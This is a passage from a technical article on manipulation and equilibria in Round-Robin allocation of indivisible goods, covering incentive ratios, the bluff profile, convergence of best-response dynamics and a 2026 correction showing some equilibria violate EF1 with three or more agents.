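The factor gets close to $n$ because A can influence what the others want later. In Tao and Yang's example, A wants a large set of goods equally, and each other agent would normally compete with her for some of them. But each of the others has one special good that makes those goods less useful to him once he has it. If A picks honestly, she takes the first special good, which starts a chain in which none of the others gets his own. With three agents, A might then get only 100 of 300 goods. If she instead leaves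 the special goods alone in the first round, the other two take them and afterwards pick goods outside A's set, so she gets 298.

| Values | Round-Robin's fairness for honest agents | Round-Robin's incentive ratio | Limit on any mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | EF1 | 2 | at least 1.5 if better than 1/2-EF1 |
| Subadditive and cancelable | EF1 | 2 | at least 1.618 if 0.618-EF1 |
| Cancelable | EF1 | infinite | infinite for any fraction of EF1 |
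| Submodular | 1/2-EF1 | $n$ | above 1 if 1/2-EF1 |

### Agents who collude

Agents can also coordinate their reports. For additive values, Huang and colleagues proved that if $c$ agents do so, at least one of them increases its value by a factor of at most $c+1$. Two coordinating agents therefore cannot both more than triple their values.

The proof extends the leftover argument to a group of misreporting agents. Let A be the member of the group who picks earliest. In each round, each member's turn can add at most one leftover, so after $U$ rounds there are at most $cU$ of them. Together with the $U$ goods A has already picked, she gets at most $(c+1)U$ wanted goods. Huang and colleagues also constructed instances in which every member's gain comes as close to $c+1$ as desired, so the bound cannot be lowered.

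The limit prevents all members of the group from gaining a lot at once, but one member can gain without limit while no member loses. Here is their example with rounder numbers, where the agents pick in the order A, B, C, A.

| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If all three agents report honestly, A takes $g_1$, B takes $g_2$, C takes $g_3$ and A takes $g_4$. If A misreports to take $g_3$ first, B takes $g_1$, C takes $g_4$ and A takes $g_2$. This raises A's value from 102 to 201 and B's from 1 to 100. B's gain grows without limit as B's value for $g_1$ increases.

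B reports truthfully here, and A's report is her best one even if she ignores him, so an unlimited gain for one member need not reflect any extra incentive to collude. C loses half of his value.

### How hard is it to find the best lie?

Against a single rival, B, A can easily find her best report. To get a particular bundle, she should pick its goods in the order B ranks them, because B takes his favourites first. If that fails, no other report can get her the bundle. To find her best bundle, she goes through the goods from her favourite down and keeps each one she can get together with those she has already kept. In the first example, she keeps x and then y, because she can get both by picking y first. She needs to know both rankings, but not how much more she likes one good than another.

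*Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret, Lang et al., 2016) showed that this method can fail against several rivals, contrary to what Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang had proposed in 2014. The counterexample uses the picking order A, B, C, A. A values goods $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ at 3.1, 3, 2 and 1. B ranks them $c,d,a,b$, and C ranks them $a,b,c,d$.

The method keeps $a$, rules out adding $b$ or $c$, and adds $d$, for a total of 4.1. But if A takes $c$ first, B takes $d$ instead and C takes $a$, so A also gets $b$, for a total of 5. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both bundles would be worth 5, so the best lie can now depend on A's exact values and not only on A's ranking.

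Aziz and colleagues proved that finding a best response is NP-hard for general picking sequences and any number of agents. No fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a logical formula into a division problem. For each variable, A has to choose between two goods that she values almost equally, one for "true" and one for "false". Her choice changes which goods other agents take next and how soon they try to take the goods she wants at the end. She gets all of those last goods only if her choices make the formula true, so finding her best report is as hard as solving the formula.

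The 2021 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues cites this theorem for Round-Robin. But the 2016 proof uses a sequence in which A takes many turns in a row at the end, so by itself it settles the question only for picking sequences in general, not for Round-Robin specifically.

Xiao and Ling, and independently Flammini and Gilbert, found that a best response can be computed in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed. Flammini and Gilbert's method lets A save her turns. Whenever another agent is about to take a good, the method tries both letting him take it and having A use a saved turn to have taken it earlier, in which case he moves on to his next choice. At the end, A uses any saved turns on the best goods left.

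In the counterexample above, A saves her first turn, uses it to take $c$ when B is about to, and gets $b$ with her last turn. The rest of the process depends only on the number of saved turns and each rival's favourite remaining good, so there are at most about $m^n$ situations to examine. The calculation takes on the order of $n\cdot m^{n+1}$ steps. For four brothers and 30 pieces of furniture, that is about 100 million steps, which a laptop can easily do. For ten siblings and 1,400 items, it is about $4\times10^{35}$, far more than any computer can do.

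### Does the difficulty protect honest agents?

Flammini and Gilbert mention the hope that agents will tend to be honest if good lies are too hard to find. Tao and Yang give this as one reason to accept a mechanism with a small incentive ratio. They add that agents rarely know each other's preferences and that the ratio describes the worst case.

The computational part of this protection is weak. It doesn't help when there are only a few agents, as in a divorce or a family of four. Even in larger groups, Flammini and Gilbert found that finding the best misreport stays manageable when the other agents' rankings are similar, as they tend to be when everybody wants the same few things. If the others all rank the goods the same way, they act like a single rival, and the simple method for two agents is enough.

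An agent can also gain from a misreport that is not optimal. She can guess the other agents' rankings, run the procedure on a few possible reports of her own, and submit whichever gives her the best bundle. We cannot infer from NP-hardness how often such rough attempts succeed.

Ignorance of the others' rankings is a better safeguard against misreporting. In the first example, A lost one point by guessing wrong. Gkatzelis and colleagues showed that, in their variant of Round-Robin, agents do best by reporting honestly if they consider all rankings by the others equally likely. But people often know which goods are popular, and that may be enough for them to gain by misreporting.

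### What students did at Harvard

Harvard Business School's course draft is a test of this with real people. Students submit rankings of courses, and a computer picks for them using balanced alternation. Each course has many seats, and students can pick it until the seats run out.

In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2012) study this draft using unusual data that include both the rankings students submitted and their true preferences. This let them compare the two directly instead of inferring misreports from the outcomes.

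The theory predicts that students will rank popular courses higher than they really like them and leave less popular favourites for later rounds, as A did with x. Budish and Cantillon's earlier *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems* adds that this incentive does not disappear as the number of students grows. In many other markets, a single participant among hundreds has almost no influence and therefore little to gain by lying. Here, a student can gain without influencing the others, as long as she knows that a popular course will fill up in the first rounds and an unpopular one will not.

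As predicted, students overstated their preference for popular courses, which made those courses more congested. They could do this without solving an NP-hard problem. When one student exaggerates, popular courses fill up sooner, so the others have a stronger reason to exaggerate too. Budish and Cantillon found that the misreporting significantly reduced students' welfare.

Budish and Cantillon found that average welfare, measured before the random order was drawn, was still higher under the manipulated draft than under random serial dictatorship, a truthful mechanism. They attribute this to "callousness" in serial dictatorship, where a student who chooses early fills her schedule with courses she cares little about, even when they are the favourites of students who choose later.

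Suppose, for example, Ann and Ben each take two of four one-seat courses. Ann values the courses at 10, 3, 2 and 0, and Ben values them at 3, 10, 2 and 0. Under serial dictatorship, whoever goes first takes the first two courses, worth 13 in total, and leaves the other student with 2, so each expects 7.5. In a draft where both pick honestly, each gets the course they value at 10 and one of them also gets the course worth 2, so each expects 11.

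The comparison covers one school and one type of draft, and the alternative rule was far from EF1. But it shows that a mechanism can perform much worse because of lying and still serve people better than one under which no one gains by lying. Budish and Cantillon went on to design a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour.

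## Does Round-Robin have an equilibrium, and do agents reach it?

A chain of reactions like the one among the Harvard students may never end. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to switch and there is no pure Nash equilibrium. Round-Robin, however, always has one when values are additive. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2023) described it as the only fair procedure for more than two agents known to have equilibria.

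### The bluff profile

Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh (2017), in *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation*, construct an equilibrium in two steps.

1. Run the procedure on the agents' honest rankings and list the goods in the order in which the agents pick them, $h_1,h_2,\dots,h_m$.
2. Let every agent submit this list as her ranking.

In the *bluff profile*, every agent submits the same list, which ranks the goods in the order they are picked when everyone is honest. For the estate of Ann, Ben and Cleo, the list is car, clock, desk, lamp, mirror. If all three submit it, Ann gets the car and the lamp, Ben the clock and the mirror, and Cleo the desk, just as when they are honest. The bluff profile always produces the honest allocation, because at each turn the first good left on the list is the one the same agent took in the honest run. That allocation is EF1 by the agents' true values.

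In the example with the goods x, y and z, where A picks first and last, the list is x, y, z. B likes x least but ranks it first. This does not hurt him as long as A takes x at once, and it removes her reason to leave x for later, because he would then take it.

### Why no agent can do better

Suppose agent $i$ picks at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_k$ of the picking order. In the bluff profile she gets $h_{t_1},\dots,h_{t_k}$. Now suppose she submits a different ranking while everyone else keeps the list, and let $Y$ be the bundle of $k$ goods she gets.

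First, $Y$ contains at most $r-1$ of the $t_r-1$ goods listed before $h_{t_r}$. Suppose it contained at least $r$. Agent $i$ has only $r-1$ turns before position $t_r$, so at least one of these $t_r-1$ goods would still be available then. Since the other agents always take the first good left on the list, they would have spent all $t_r-r$ of their earlier turns on these goods. That leaves at most $r-1$ for agent $i$, a contradiction.

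Now number the goods in $Y$ in list order, $y_1,\dots,y_k$. By the count, $y_r$ stands at position $t_r$ or later. In the honest run it was therefore still available at turn $t_r$, when agent $i$ chose $h_{t_r}$ as her favourite. So $v_i(y_r)\le v_i(h_{t_r})$, and adding up gives

$$v_i(Y)=\sum_{r=1}^{k}v_i(y_r)\ \le\ \sum_{r=1}^{k}v_i(h_{t_r}).$$

Ann gains nothing from her new report. In the estate, she picks first and fourth. Whatever she reports, she gets at most one of the car, the clock and the desk. Her other good is then the lamp or the mirror, so she cannot do better than the car and the lamp.

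The proof works for any picking sequence. It uses only the agents' rankings of the goods, so the bluff profile is an equilibrium for all additive values consistent with those rankings. The bluff profile can be computed with one run of the procedure, even though finding a best response to arbitrary reports is NP-hard for picking sequences in general.

Aziz and colleagues proved the result differently. They began with agents who value each good more than all the goods they rank below it combined. Such an agent should never pass over her favourite, because the next picker would take it and nothing could make up for the loss. They then observed that the other agents act as a single rival because they all submit the same ranking, and that an agent's best bundle against a single rival depends only on the rankings. The result therefore extends to all values with the same rankings.

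Their proof assumes that every good has a positive value and that no agent is indifferent between two goods. The 2026 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues removes both assumptions by adding tiny amounts, proportional to some $\delta>0$, to the goods' values to break ties. The bluff profile is an equilibrium for every $\delta>0$, so it is also one in the limit as $\delta$ goes to 0. The counting proof does not need this step, since it requires only that an honest agent picks a good worth at least as much to her as any other remaining good. With ties, there may be several honest picking orders and therefore several bluff profiles, and all of them are equilibria.

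### One instance, several outcomes

The example with goods x, y and z also has another equilibrium, with a different outcome. A tells her profitable lie, ranking y above x, and B reports honestly. A gets her two favourite goods, x and y. B picks only once, after y is gone, and gets z, which he prefers to x. Neither can gain by changing their report. A prefers this equilibrium, while B prefers the bluff profile, in which he gets y.

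Aziz and colleagues find a second equilibrium for two agents, which they call the *crossout profile*, by working backwards from the last turn. Whoever has that turn gets the good the other agent likes least. Here A picks last and B likes x least, so A gets x, and we cross out both the good and the turn. B has the last remaining turn and gets z, which A likes least of the two goods left, and A gets y. Both agents submit the resulting order of picks, y, z, x.

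An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than the honest outcome. In an example from the same paper, three agents pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

| Agent | True ranking | Report | Bundle at this equilibrium | Bundle if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f | c, f, a, b, d, e | a, c | a, b |
| 2 | e, f, b, a, d, c | b, a, e, c, d, f | e, b | e, f |
| 3 | c, f, e, d, a, b | f, e, d, a, b, c | f, d | c, d |

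Agent 1 takes c, which agent 3 wants; agent 3 takes f, which agent 2 wants; and agent 2 takes b, which agent 1 wants. No agent can undo this alone. If agent 1 took a first, for example, agent 2 would still take b, and agent 1 would end up with a and c again. The bluff profile is also an equilibrium and gives all three better bundles, but they can reach it only by changing their reports together.

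So the bluff profile guarantees that some equilibrium is EF1. Whether all of them are is a separate question.

### Values that are not additive

The proof pairs $y_r$ with $h_{t_r}$ and uses additivity only in the last step, when it sums the values. The 2023 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues shows that this step also works for cancelable values: if each good in one bundle is worth at least as much as its partner in another, the first bundle is worth at least as much as the second. The bluff profile is therefore an exact equilibrium for cancelable values too, and its outcome is still EF1.

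Submodular values are harder because a good's value to an agent depends on what she already has, which a single ranking cannot capture. The paper therefore builds the lists from a run in which each agent, at her turn, takes the good that adds the most value to her bundle. When everyone submits these lists, no agent can more than double her value by changing her report, so the profile is a *1/2-approximate equilibrium*. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no agent can get more than $1/\alpha$ times her current value by changing her report.

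The pairing gives a short proof. Let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be the agent's goods under the list, in the order she gets them, let $X$ be the set of them, and write $v(g\mid S)$ for what $g$ adds to a bundle $S$. Since $y_r$ was available when she chose $x_r$, it would have added no more than $x_r$ did. Diminishing returns then give

$$v(Y)\le v(X\cup Y)\le v(X)+\sum_{r}v(y_r\mid x_1,\dots,x_{r-1})\le v(X)+\sum_{r}v(x_r\mid x_1,\dots,x_{r-1})=2\,v(X).$$

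The factor of 2 is the best possible for this profile. To restate the paper's example with furniture, suppose Ann and Ben both value a piano at 2, a red sofa at 1, a lamp at 0.99, a blue sofa at 0.98 and a green sofa at 0.97, but Ben has room for only one sofa. Ann picks first and takes the piano, Ben takes the red sofa, and Ann takes the lamp. Ben is left with a second sofa he cannot use, so his bundle is worth 1. If he ranked the lamp first and the blue sofa second, Ann would take the red sofa, and his bundle would be worth 1.97.

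Other reports might come closer to an exact equilibrium, but there is a limit to how close they can come. In another example, two agents share four goods. Each good alone is worth 2 to either agent, and any three or more are worth 4. Agent 1 values the pairs $\{g_1,g_4\}$ and $\{g_2,g_3\}$ at 4 and all other pairs at 3, while agent 2 values those two pairs at 3 and all others at 4. Each agent gets two goods, so one agent's pair is always worth 4 to them and the other's is worth 3.

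The agent whose bundle is worth 3 can always get one worth 4 by changing their report. If agent 2 ranks $g_2$ or $g_3$ first, agent 1 can get $g_1$ and $g_4$, and otherwise she can get $g_2$ and $g_3$. After agent 1's first pick, agent 2 can get the good that agent 1 ranks last together with either of the other two, and at least one of these pairs is worth 4 to him. So no report profile is better than a 3/4-approximate equilibrium. For submodular values, the best approximation factor that some profile achieves in every instance therefore lies between 1/2 and 3/4.

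### Do agents get there by reacting to each other?

Agents might reach an equilibrium without planning it, by repeatedly adjusting their reports. *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin* (Lucet, Surugue and colleagues, 2026) studies this process for additive values. The agents start with honest reports and can all see each other's rankings. One agent at a time switches to a best response, without considering how the others may react. Nobody receives any goods until the process stops. The paper suggests that research teams sharing a facility could use this process to revise their requests for time slots until nobody wants a change.

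If agents keep switching to their best responses, the process may never stop. Aziz and colleagues found a cycle with two agents and ten goods, and Lucet and colleagues later found one with four goods. To illustrate the smaller cycle with household goods, suppose Ann picks first and values the car at 4, the desk at 3, the lamp at 2 and the clock at 1. Ben values the desk at 4, the clock at 3, the car at 2 and the lamp at 1.

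| Step | Change of report | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both are honest | car, lamp (6) | desk, clock (7) |
| 1 | Ann: desk, car, lamp, clock | desk, car (7) | clock, lamp (4) |
| 2 | Ben: car, lamp, clock, desk | desk, lamp (5) | car, clock (5) |
| 3 | Ann: car, desk, lamp, clock | car, desk (7) | lamp, clock (4) |
| 4 | Ben: desk, clock, car, lamp | car, lamp (6) | desk, clock (7) |

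After step 4 both reports are honest again, so the cycle can repeat. Ann tries to delay picking the car or the desk, whichever Ben is not about to take, and Ben responds by taking it.

The cycle depends on which best response Ben chooses. In step 2, any ranking with the car above the lamp and the clock would have given him the same bundle. If he had reported desk, car, clock, lamp, Ann could not have obtained both the car and the desk. Her best bundle would have been the car and the lamp, leaving Ben with his two favourite goods, and the process would have stopped. An agent who does not look ahead has no reason to prefer either report.

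No smaller example exists, because with at most one more good than agents, only the first agent can pick twice. The others get at most one good each and cannot gain by lying, so the process ends after one change.

Lucet and colleagues then asked whether the process would always stop if agents could make only simple changes to their current reports.

| Allowed change | Does the process always stop? |
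|---|---|
| Move one good to another place | No, it can cycle with two agents and four goods |
| Swap any two goods | No, it can cycle with two agents and four goods |
| Swap two neighbouring goods | Yes with two agents and four goods, but it can cycle with three agents and five goods |
| Item-preserving swap | Yes, with any number of agents and goods |

For swaps of neighbouring goods, they conjecture that the process always stops with two agents, however many goods there are.

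In an *item-preserving swap*, an agent moves down a good she currently gets, moves another good up into its place, and still gets the first good afterwards. A gained this way in the example with x, y and z, where she ranked y above x and got both.

With two agents, such swaps make the reports more alike. Suppose Ann still gets the car after swapping its place in her ranking with that of the clock, which she had ranked lower. The swap can change her bundle only if Ben ranks the clock above the car, so after a profitable swap both agents do. The swap does not increase the total number of disagreements about other pairs, so the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree falls each time. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the process stops after at most that many swaps, or 435 for 30 goods.

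This argument fails with three agents, because a swap that brings one agent's ranking closer to a second agent's can move it further from a third's. Lucet and colleagues instead record, for each turn, how far down her ranking the picker must go to find a remaining good. After each profitable item-preserving swap, the first of these numbers to change increases. At turn $s$ only $s-1$ goods are gone, so the number is at most $s$, and there are at most $m!$ possible records. The process therefore stops within $m!-1$ swaps. For 30 goods this bound is about $2.7\times10^{32}$, so the theorem rules out endless cycles but does not guarantee that agents finish in a reasonable time.

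The process may also stop at reports that are not an equilibrium, because an agent may have a profitable change that is not an item-preserving swap. In an example with three agents and six goods, the third agent values her final bundle at 4 and the first agent's bundle, without its best good, at 5, which violates EF1. She could get a bundle worth 6 by going back to her honest report, but she would have to give up one of her goods.

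### What the agents have to know

An agent can work out the bluff ranking only by knowing the picking order and everyone's true ranking, but doesn't need to know how much anyone values each good. An organiser who wanted to recommend the bluff ranking would also need the true rankings, which the agents may misreport.

Each agent must also expect the others to bluff. With the goods x, y and z, B picks only once, so an honest report gets him the best good left, whatever A does. Ranking x first never gets him more, and if A passes x over, he ends up with it, though he likes it least. He therefore has a reason to bluff only if A learns his ranking before she submits hers. If A expects him to be honest, she ranks y first, and his bluff gets him x. In general, an agent who faces bluffing rivals gets the same bundle from an honest report as from the bluff ranking, so the bluffs sustain the equilibrium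 only by deterring the other agents from deviating.

Lucet and colleagues also considered agents who see only the allocation and not each other's reports. Suppose A has reported honestly and sees that she got x and z while B got y. She can infer that B ranked y above z, so B's report was x, y, z; y, x, z; or y, z, x. If she now ranks y first, her bundle is worth 3 in the first two cases and 5 in the third, compared with the 4 she has. Whether she does so depends on how she deals with this uncertainty.

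- An *optimistic* agent looks only at the best case, so she changes her report in the hope of getting 5.
- An *expected-utility maximiser* treats the three cases as equally likely. Her average would be 11/3, so she stays honest.
- A *cautious* agent changes her report only if the change cannot hurt her in any case and helps her in at least one. She also stays honest.

Optimistic agents can cycle with only two agents and three goods, and so can expected-utility maximisers in an example with five goods. In both examples, a single agent tries a lie, gets a worse bundle, returns to honesty, and then tries the same lie again. She repeats it because the model assumes that agents forget earlier rounds. An agent who remembered the result would have a reason not to lie that way again. The second example also shows a limit of Gkatzelis and colleagues' result on honesty under neutral beliefs. Once an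 agent has seen a single allocation, she can rule out some rankings, and a lie may then look profitable.

Cautious agents never depart from honest reports, under Round-Robin or any other picking sequence. Whatever the others reported, an agent would have seen the same allocation if each of them had ranked the goods in the order they were picked. She cannot rule out that they did, and in that case any lie that changes her bundle would leave her worse off.

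The process therefore stops before any agent changes a report, and the agents receive the honest allocation, which the bluff profile also produces. Their reports need not be an equilibrium, because A could still gain by ranking y first if she knew that B ranked x last.

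## Is every equilibrium of Round-Robin EF1?

Every equilibrium of Round-Robin is EF1 when there are two agents. With three or more, the bluff profile is still EF1, but other equilibria can leave an agent with more envy than EF1 allows. Many papers state that every equilibrium is EF1 for any number of agents because they rely on a theorem published in 2021 and refuted in October 2026 by most of the same researchers.

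### Two agents

Amanatidis and colleagues proved the two-agent case in their 2021 paper by comparing each agent's equilibrium bundle with the bundle she would get by reporting honestly. Suppose Ann picks first, Ben picks second, and their reports form an equilibrium.

If Ann reported honestly, she would not envy Ben, whatever he reported. Since there are only two agents, she would get at least half of her total value. Her equilibrium report is a best response, so it also gives her at least half. Ben gets everything else, which is worth at most half to her, so she does not envy him.

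Now let $h$ be the good that Ann picks first in the equilibrium. Ben cannot influence this pick, because it happens before his first turn. From then on he is the first picker in a division of the remaining goods, and by reporting honestly he would get at least half of their value. His best response does at least as well, so

$$v_B(A_B)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,v_B(M\setminus\{h\}).$$

The other half at most is what Ann holds besides $h$. Removing $h$ from her bundle therefore ends any envy Ben has.

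Each half of the proof requires only that one agent plays a best response, so that agent sees the allocation as EF1 even if the other agent's report is a mistake. In their 2026 correction, Amanatidis and colleagues extended the two-agent result to every recursively balanced sequence. When the order changes between rounds, an agent who picks honestly can lose some of her best goods. They therefore consider a different deviation, in which she first secures those goods she already gets that she values above every good she doesn't get, then picks honestly.

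### Why a third agent matters

With two agents, Ann gets every good that Ben does not, so a lower bound on Ben's value for his own bundle gives an upper bound on his value for hers. Suppose Cleo joins them and Ben values his bundle at a third of the total or more. Ann's and Cleo's bundles together are then worth at most two thirds of the total to him, but Ann's alone may be worth nearly that much.

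The EF1 guarantee for honest agents does not help either, because Ben's switch to an honest report would also change what Ann receives.

The 2021 conference paper noted that the simple argument does not extend beyond two agents and gave a long proof for any number. The theorem also appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2024. In October 2026, five of the six authors and Haris Aziz published a counterexample to the theorem with three agents and eight goods.

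### The counterexample

Ann, Ben and Cleo pick in that order, so Ann and Ben get three goods each and Cleo gets two. Their true values are as follows.

| | a | b | c | x | y | z | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They submit these rankings:

- Ann: a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q
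- Ben: x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q
- Cleo: p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c

| Turn | Agent | Pick | Goods left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | a | b, c, x, y, z, p, q |
| 2 | Ben | x | b, c, y, z, p, q |
| 3 | Cleo | p | b, c, y, z, q |
| 4 | Ann | b | c, y, z, q |
| 5 | Ben | y | c, z, q |
| 6 | Cleo | q | c, z |
| 7 | Ann | c | z |
| 8 | Ben | z | none |

Ben's bundle is worth 15 to him. Ann's is worth 24 to him, and still 16 after we remove any one of her goods, so the allocation is not EF1. The reports form an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing their own. Ann always gets three goods and Cleo always gets two, and each values all goods equally, so neither can gain and we only need to check Ben's report.

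Ann takes a before Ben's first turn, and he can get at most one of b and c. If he takes one of them on his first turn, Ann takes the other on her second. If he takes neither, she takes b, leaving only c. Without b or c, his best bundle is x, y and z, worth 15. With one of them and at most one of x, y and z, he gets at most $8+5+2=15$. He can do better only with one of b and c and two of x, y and z, a bundle worth 18.

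He would have to take b or c on one of his first two turns, because otherwise Ann takes c on her third. Suppose he does, and takes x, y or z on the other. Ann then has a and whichever of b and c he left, and Cleo has p. The remaining goods are q and two of x, y and z. Cleo ranks x and y above q, and at least one of them remains, so she takes one. Ann ranks x, y and z above q, so she takes the last of the three. Ben gets q and again has 15.

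An honest report is one of these attempts that fail to help Ben. He would get b, x and q, worth 15 to him, and Ann would get a, c and z. Without the good he values most, her bundle would be worth only 13 to him, so his envy would be within the EF1 limit. The two-agent argument does not carry over because an honest report would change Ann's bundle without giving Ben more than he has now. Ben's current bundle is worth more than a third of his total value of 43, so the current allocation is proportional for him, but it is still not EF1.

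Cleo's ranking keeps Ben from deviating. If she ranked q second, Ben could take b and then x, Cleo would take q, Ann would take y, and Ben would finish with z, for a total of 18. Because Cleo ranks x and y above q, she would take x or y, which Ben wants, if he took b or c. In the equilibrium she takes neither, since Ben has already taken both by her second turn.

### Does it depend on ties?

The example does not depend on Ann and Cleo being indifferent between all goods, or on several of Ben's reports giving him exactly 15. Small changes to the values remove both features. If Ann values a, b and c above everything else, and Cleo values p and q above everything else, each gets her favourite goods, so her report is still a best response.

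Now let Ben value x, y and z at 5.1 each. His bundle is worth 15.3 to him, and any other bundle he can get is worth at most 15.1, so any report that changes his bundle leaves him worse off. Ann's bundle is still worth 16 to him after one of her goods is removed. The reports are strict rankings, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the outcome either.

The example also extends to any larger number of agents. For each extra agent, who picks after Cleo, we add two goods that only this agent wants. The agent ranks them first, and everyone else ranks them last. The extra agents take their own goods, and the rest of the procedure runs as before. If Ben took one of these goods, he would waste a turn and end up with at most 13.

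### The step that failed

The 2021 proof has two stages, and the first is sound. An agent cannot influence which goods others pick before her first turn. If we remove those goods, she becomes the first picker of what remains. So it would be enough to show that a first picker who plays a best response envies nobody. Removing one early pick from each rival's bundle would then eliminate every other agent's envy, as in the two-agent proof.

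An honest first picker envies nobody, so the second stage tries to replace a lying first picker with an honest stand-in. The stand-in has values of her own, which must satisfy three conditions:

1. If she reports them honestly, every agent gets the same bundle as before.
2. She values her whole bundle as much as the original agent does.
3. She values every good outside her bundle as the original agent does.

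If such a stand-in exists, she envies nobody because she is honest, and the original agent compares the bundles in the same way.

Ben has no stand-in. If we remove a, Ben picks first from the other seven goods. His stand-in would have to value b and c at 8 each and x, y and z at 15 in total. But Ben picks x while b and c are both available, and y while c is available. An honest agent would do that only if x and y were worth at least 8 each, so x and y alone would be worth at least 16, more than the required total of 15 for all three goods. The claim about first pickers is also false, because Ben plays a best response, has goods worth 15, and envies Ann's b and c, worth 16.

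The attempted proof builds the stand-in by working backwards from the last round. Whenever the agent picks a good that isn't the most valuable one available, the construction moves value onto that good from goods she picks later. For Ben, the construction works as follows.

| Ben's turn | Pick | Best good available | Change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | z, worth 5 | z | none |
| Second | y, worth 5 | c, worth 8 | move 3 points from z to y |
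| First | x, worth 5 | b, worth 8 | needs 3 points, but only 2 are free |

The proof relies on the agent's report being a best response to show that there is always enough value to move. This is valid on Ben's second turn, because if he had taken c instead of y, he would have finished with c and q, together worth 10, the same as y and z. So z has enough value to spare.

By Ben's first turn, his values have been altered to 8 for y and 2 for z, so the value of z can be lowered by only 2 points. The value of y cannot be lowered at all, because it has to stay level with that of c. The proof rules out such a shortage by applying the best-response condition to the altered values, but the condition need not hold for them. Ben could get b, y and q by taking b and then y. His true value for this bundle is 15, no more than he already has. Its altered value is 18, because three points have moved to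 y from z, which is not in the bundle.

According to Amanatidis and colleagues, the gap is that the construction preserves the total value of the agent's bundle but not the value of other bundles that contain only some of her goods.

### When the old claim holds

The first transfer of value always uses true values, so the difficulty begins with an agent's third turn. For agents with at most two turns, EF1 can be proved directly. Suppose the first picker takes $h_1$ and then $h_2$, while a rival takes $g_1$ and then $g_2$. Since $h_2$ is the first picker's last pick and her report is a best response, she values $h_2$ at least as much as $g_2$.

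Suppose she had taken $g_1$ first. By the same count of leftover goods that limited the gain from lying to a factor of 2, at most one of the goods available at her second turn would be missing. She could therefore still get $h_2$ or $g_2$, and her bundle would be worth at least as much as $g_1$ and $g_2$ together. Her equilibrium bundle is worth at least that much, so she does not envy the rival.

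It follows that every equilibrium is EF1 if there are at most $2n+1$ goods. Only the agent who picks first can then have a third turn, and if she does, each rival has two goods. She could have taken the better of a rival's two goods at the start, so her bundle is worth at least as much as the other good. The counterexample has $2n+2$ goods, both with three agents and in the extended version, so no counterexample with fewer goods exists for any number of agents.

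### What remains of the 2021 paper

The first page of the 2021 paper now has a note that the theorem is incorrect and that the other results stand. The results that stand include the two-agent theorem and the proof that Round-Robin has a pure Nash equilibrium even when agents are indifferent between some goods. The paper's results on EFX for two agents concern a different mechanism and do not use the faulty step.

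For three or more agents, the correction replaces the theorem with weaker results: every equilibrium is 1/2-EF1 and PROP1, and no guarantee better than 2/3-EF1 is possible in general.

With three or more agents and enough goods, an organiser can no longer conclude that an allocation is EF1 because nobody wants to change their report. This matters because Amanatidis and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper that there is less need to get agents to reveal their true values if every equilibrium is fair by those values.

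### Papers that repeat the claim

The abstract of that 2023 paper presents the 2021 theorem as established, and the paper sets out to extend it. The extension has its own proof, which remains valid, that an α-approximate equilibrium is α/2-EF1 when values are subadditive and cancelable, a class that includes additive values. For exact equilibria with additive values, this gives only 1/2-EF1, which is less than the 2021 theorem claimed. After the correction, it is the largest fraction of EF1 proved for every equilibrium of Round-Robin.

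Bu and Tao mention the claim only in their survey of related work, and their lotteries over EF1 allocations do not depend on it. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser (2026), in *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents*, wrote that equilibria of Round-Robin "(approximately)" preserve its fairness, which is still accurate. They studied the 2004 algorithm that gives each good to an agent nobody envies. In several versions, an agent who plays a best response against a single rival sees the allocation as EF1. With four or more agents, every version they considered has equilibria that fall short of any fixed fraction of EF1, so Round-Robin still compares well with it.

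The correction affects Lucet and colleagues more, although their results on when the process of revising reports stops are unaffected. They motivate that process with the 2021 theorem, which they call a "striking result". They also contrast equilibria in which agents may submit any ranking with the outcomes of restricted changes, which can violate EF1. That contrast fails because equilibria in which agents may submit any ranking can violate EF1 too. Even if the research teams in their example revised their requests until no team could gain by any change, the final division of time slots might not be EF1.

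Goldberg and colleagues repeated the claim in September 2026, one month before the correction. They had found an example with three agents picking live in which the only equilibrium allocation violates EF1, and concluded that the live and reporting versions differ in fairness. Their example and proofs are correct, but their conclusion is wrong because in both versions every equilibrium is EF1 with two agents, and some equilibria violate EF1 with three.

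## How unfair can an equilibrium of Round-Robin be?

The eight-good counterexample only just misses EF1, but other equilibria miss it by more. The October 2026 correction by Amanatidis and colleagues shows that every equilibrium is at least 1/2-EF1 and that no fraction above 2/3 can be guaranteed. The proofs of 1/2-EF1 and PROP1 cover every fixed recursively balanced sequence, not only Round-Robin.

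Both guarantees hold for any agent who plays a best response, even if the other agents' reports are mistakes.

### The others are at most one good ahead on average

*Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) introduced PROP1 for groups that decide several issues together. An outcome satisfies PROP1 when every member would reach her proportional share if one more issue were decided in her favor. When dividing goods, the condition is that every agent would reach her proportional share if she received one more good.

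The proof for equilibria gives a slightly stronger inequality than PROP1. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s value for the best good she does not receive. Then

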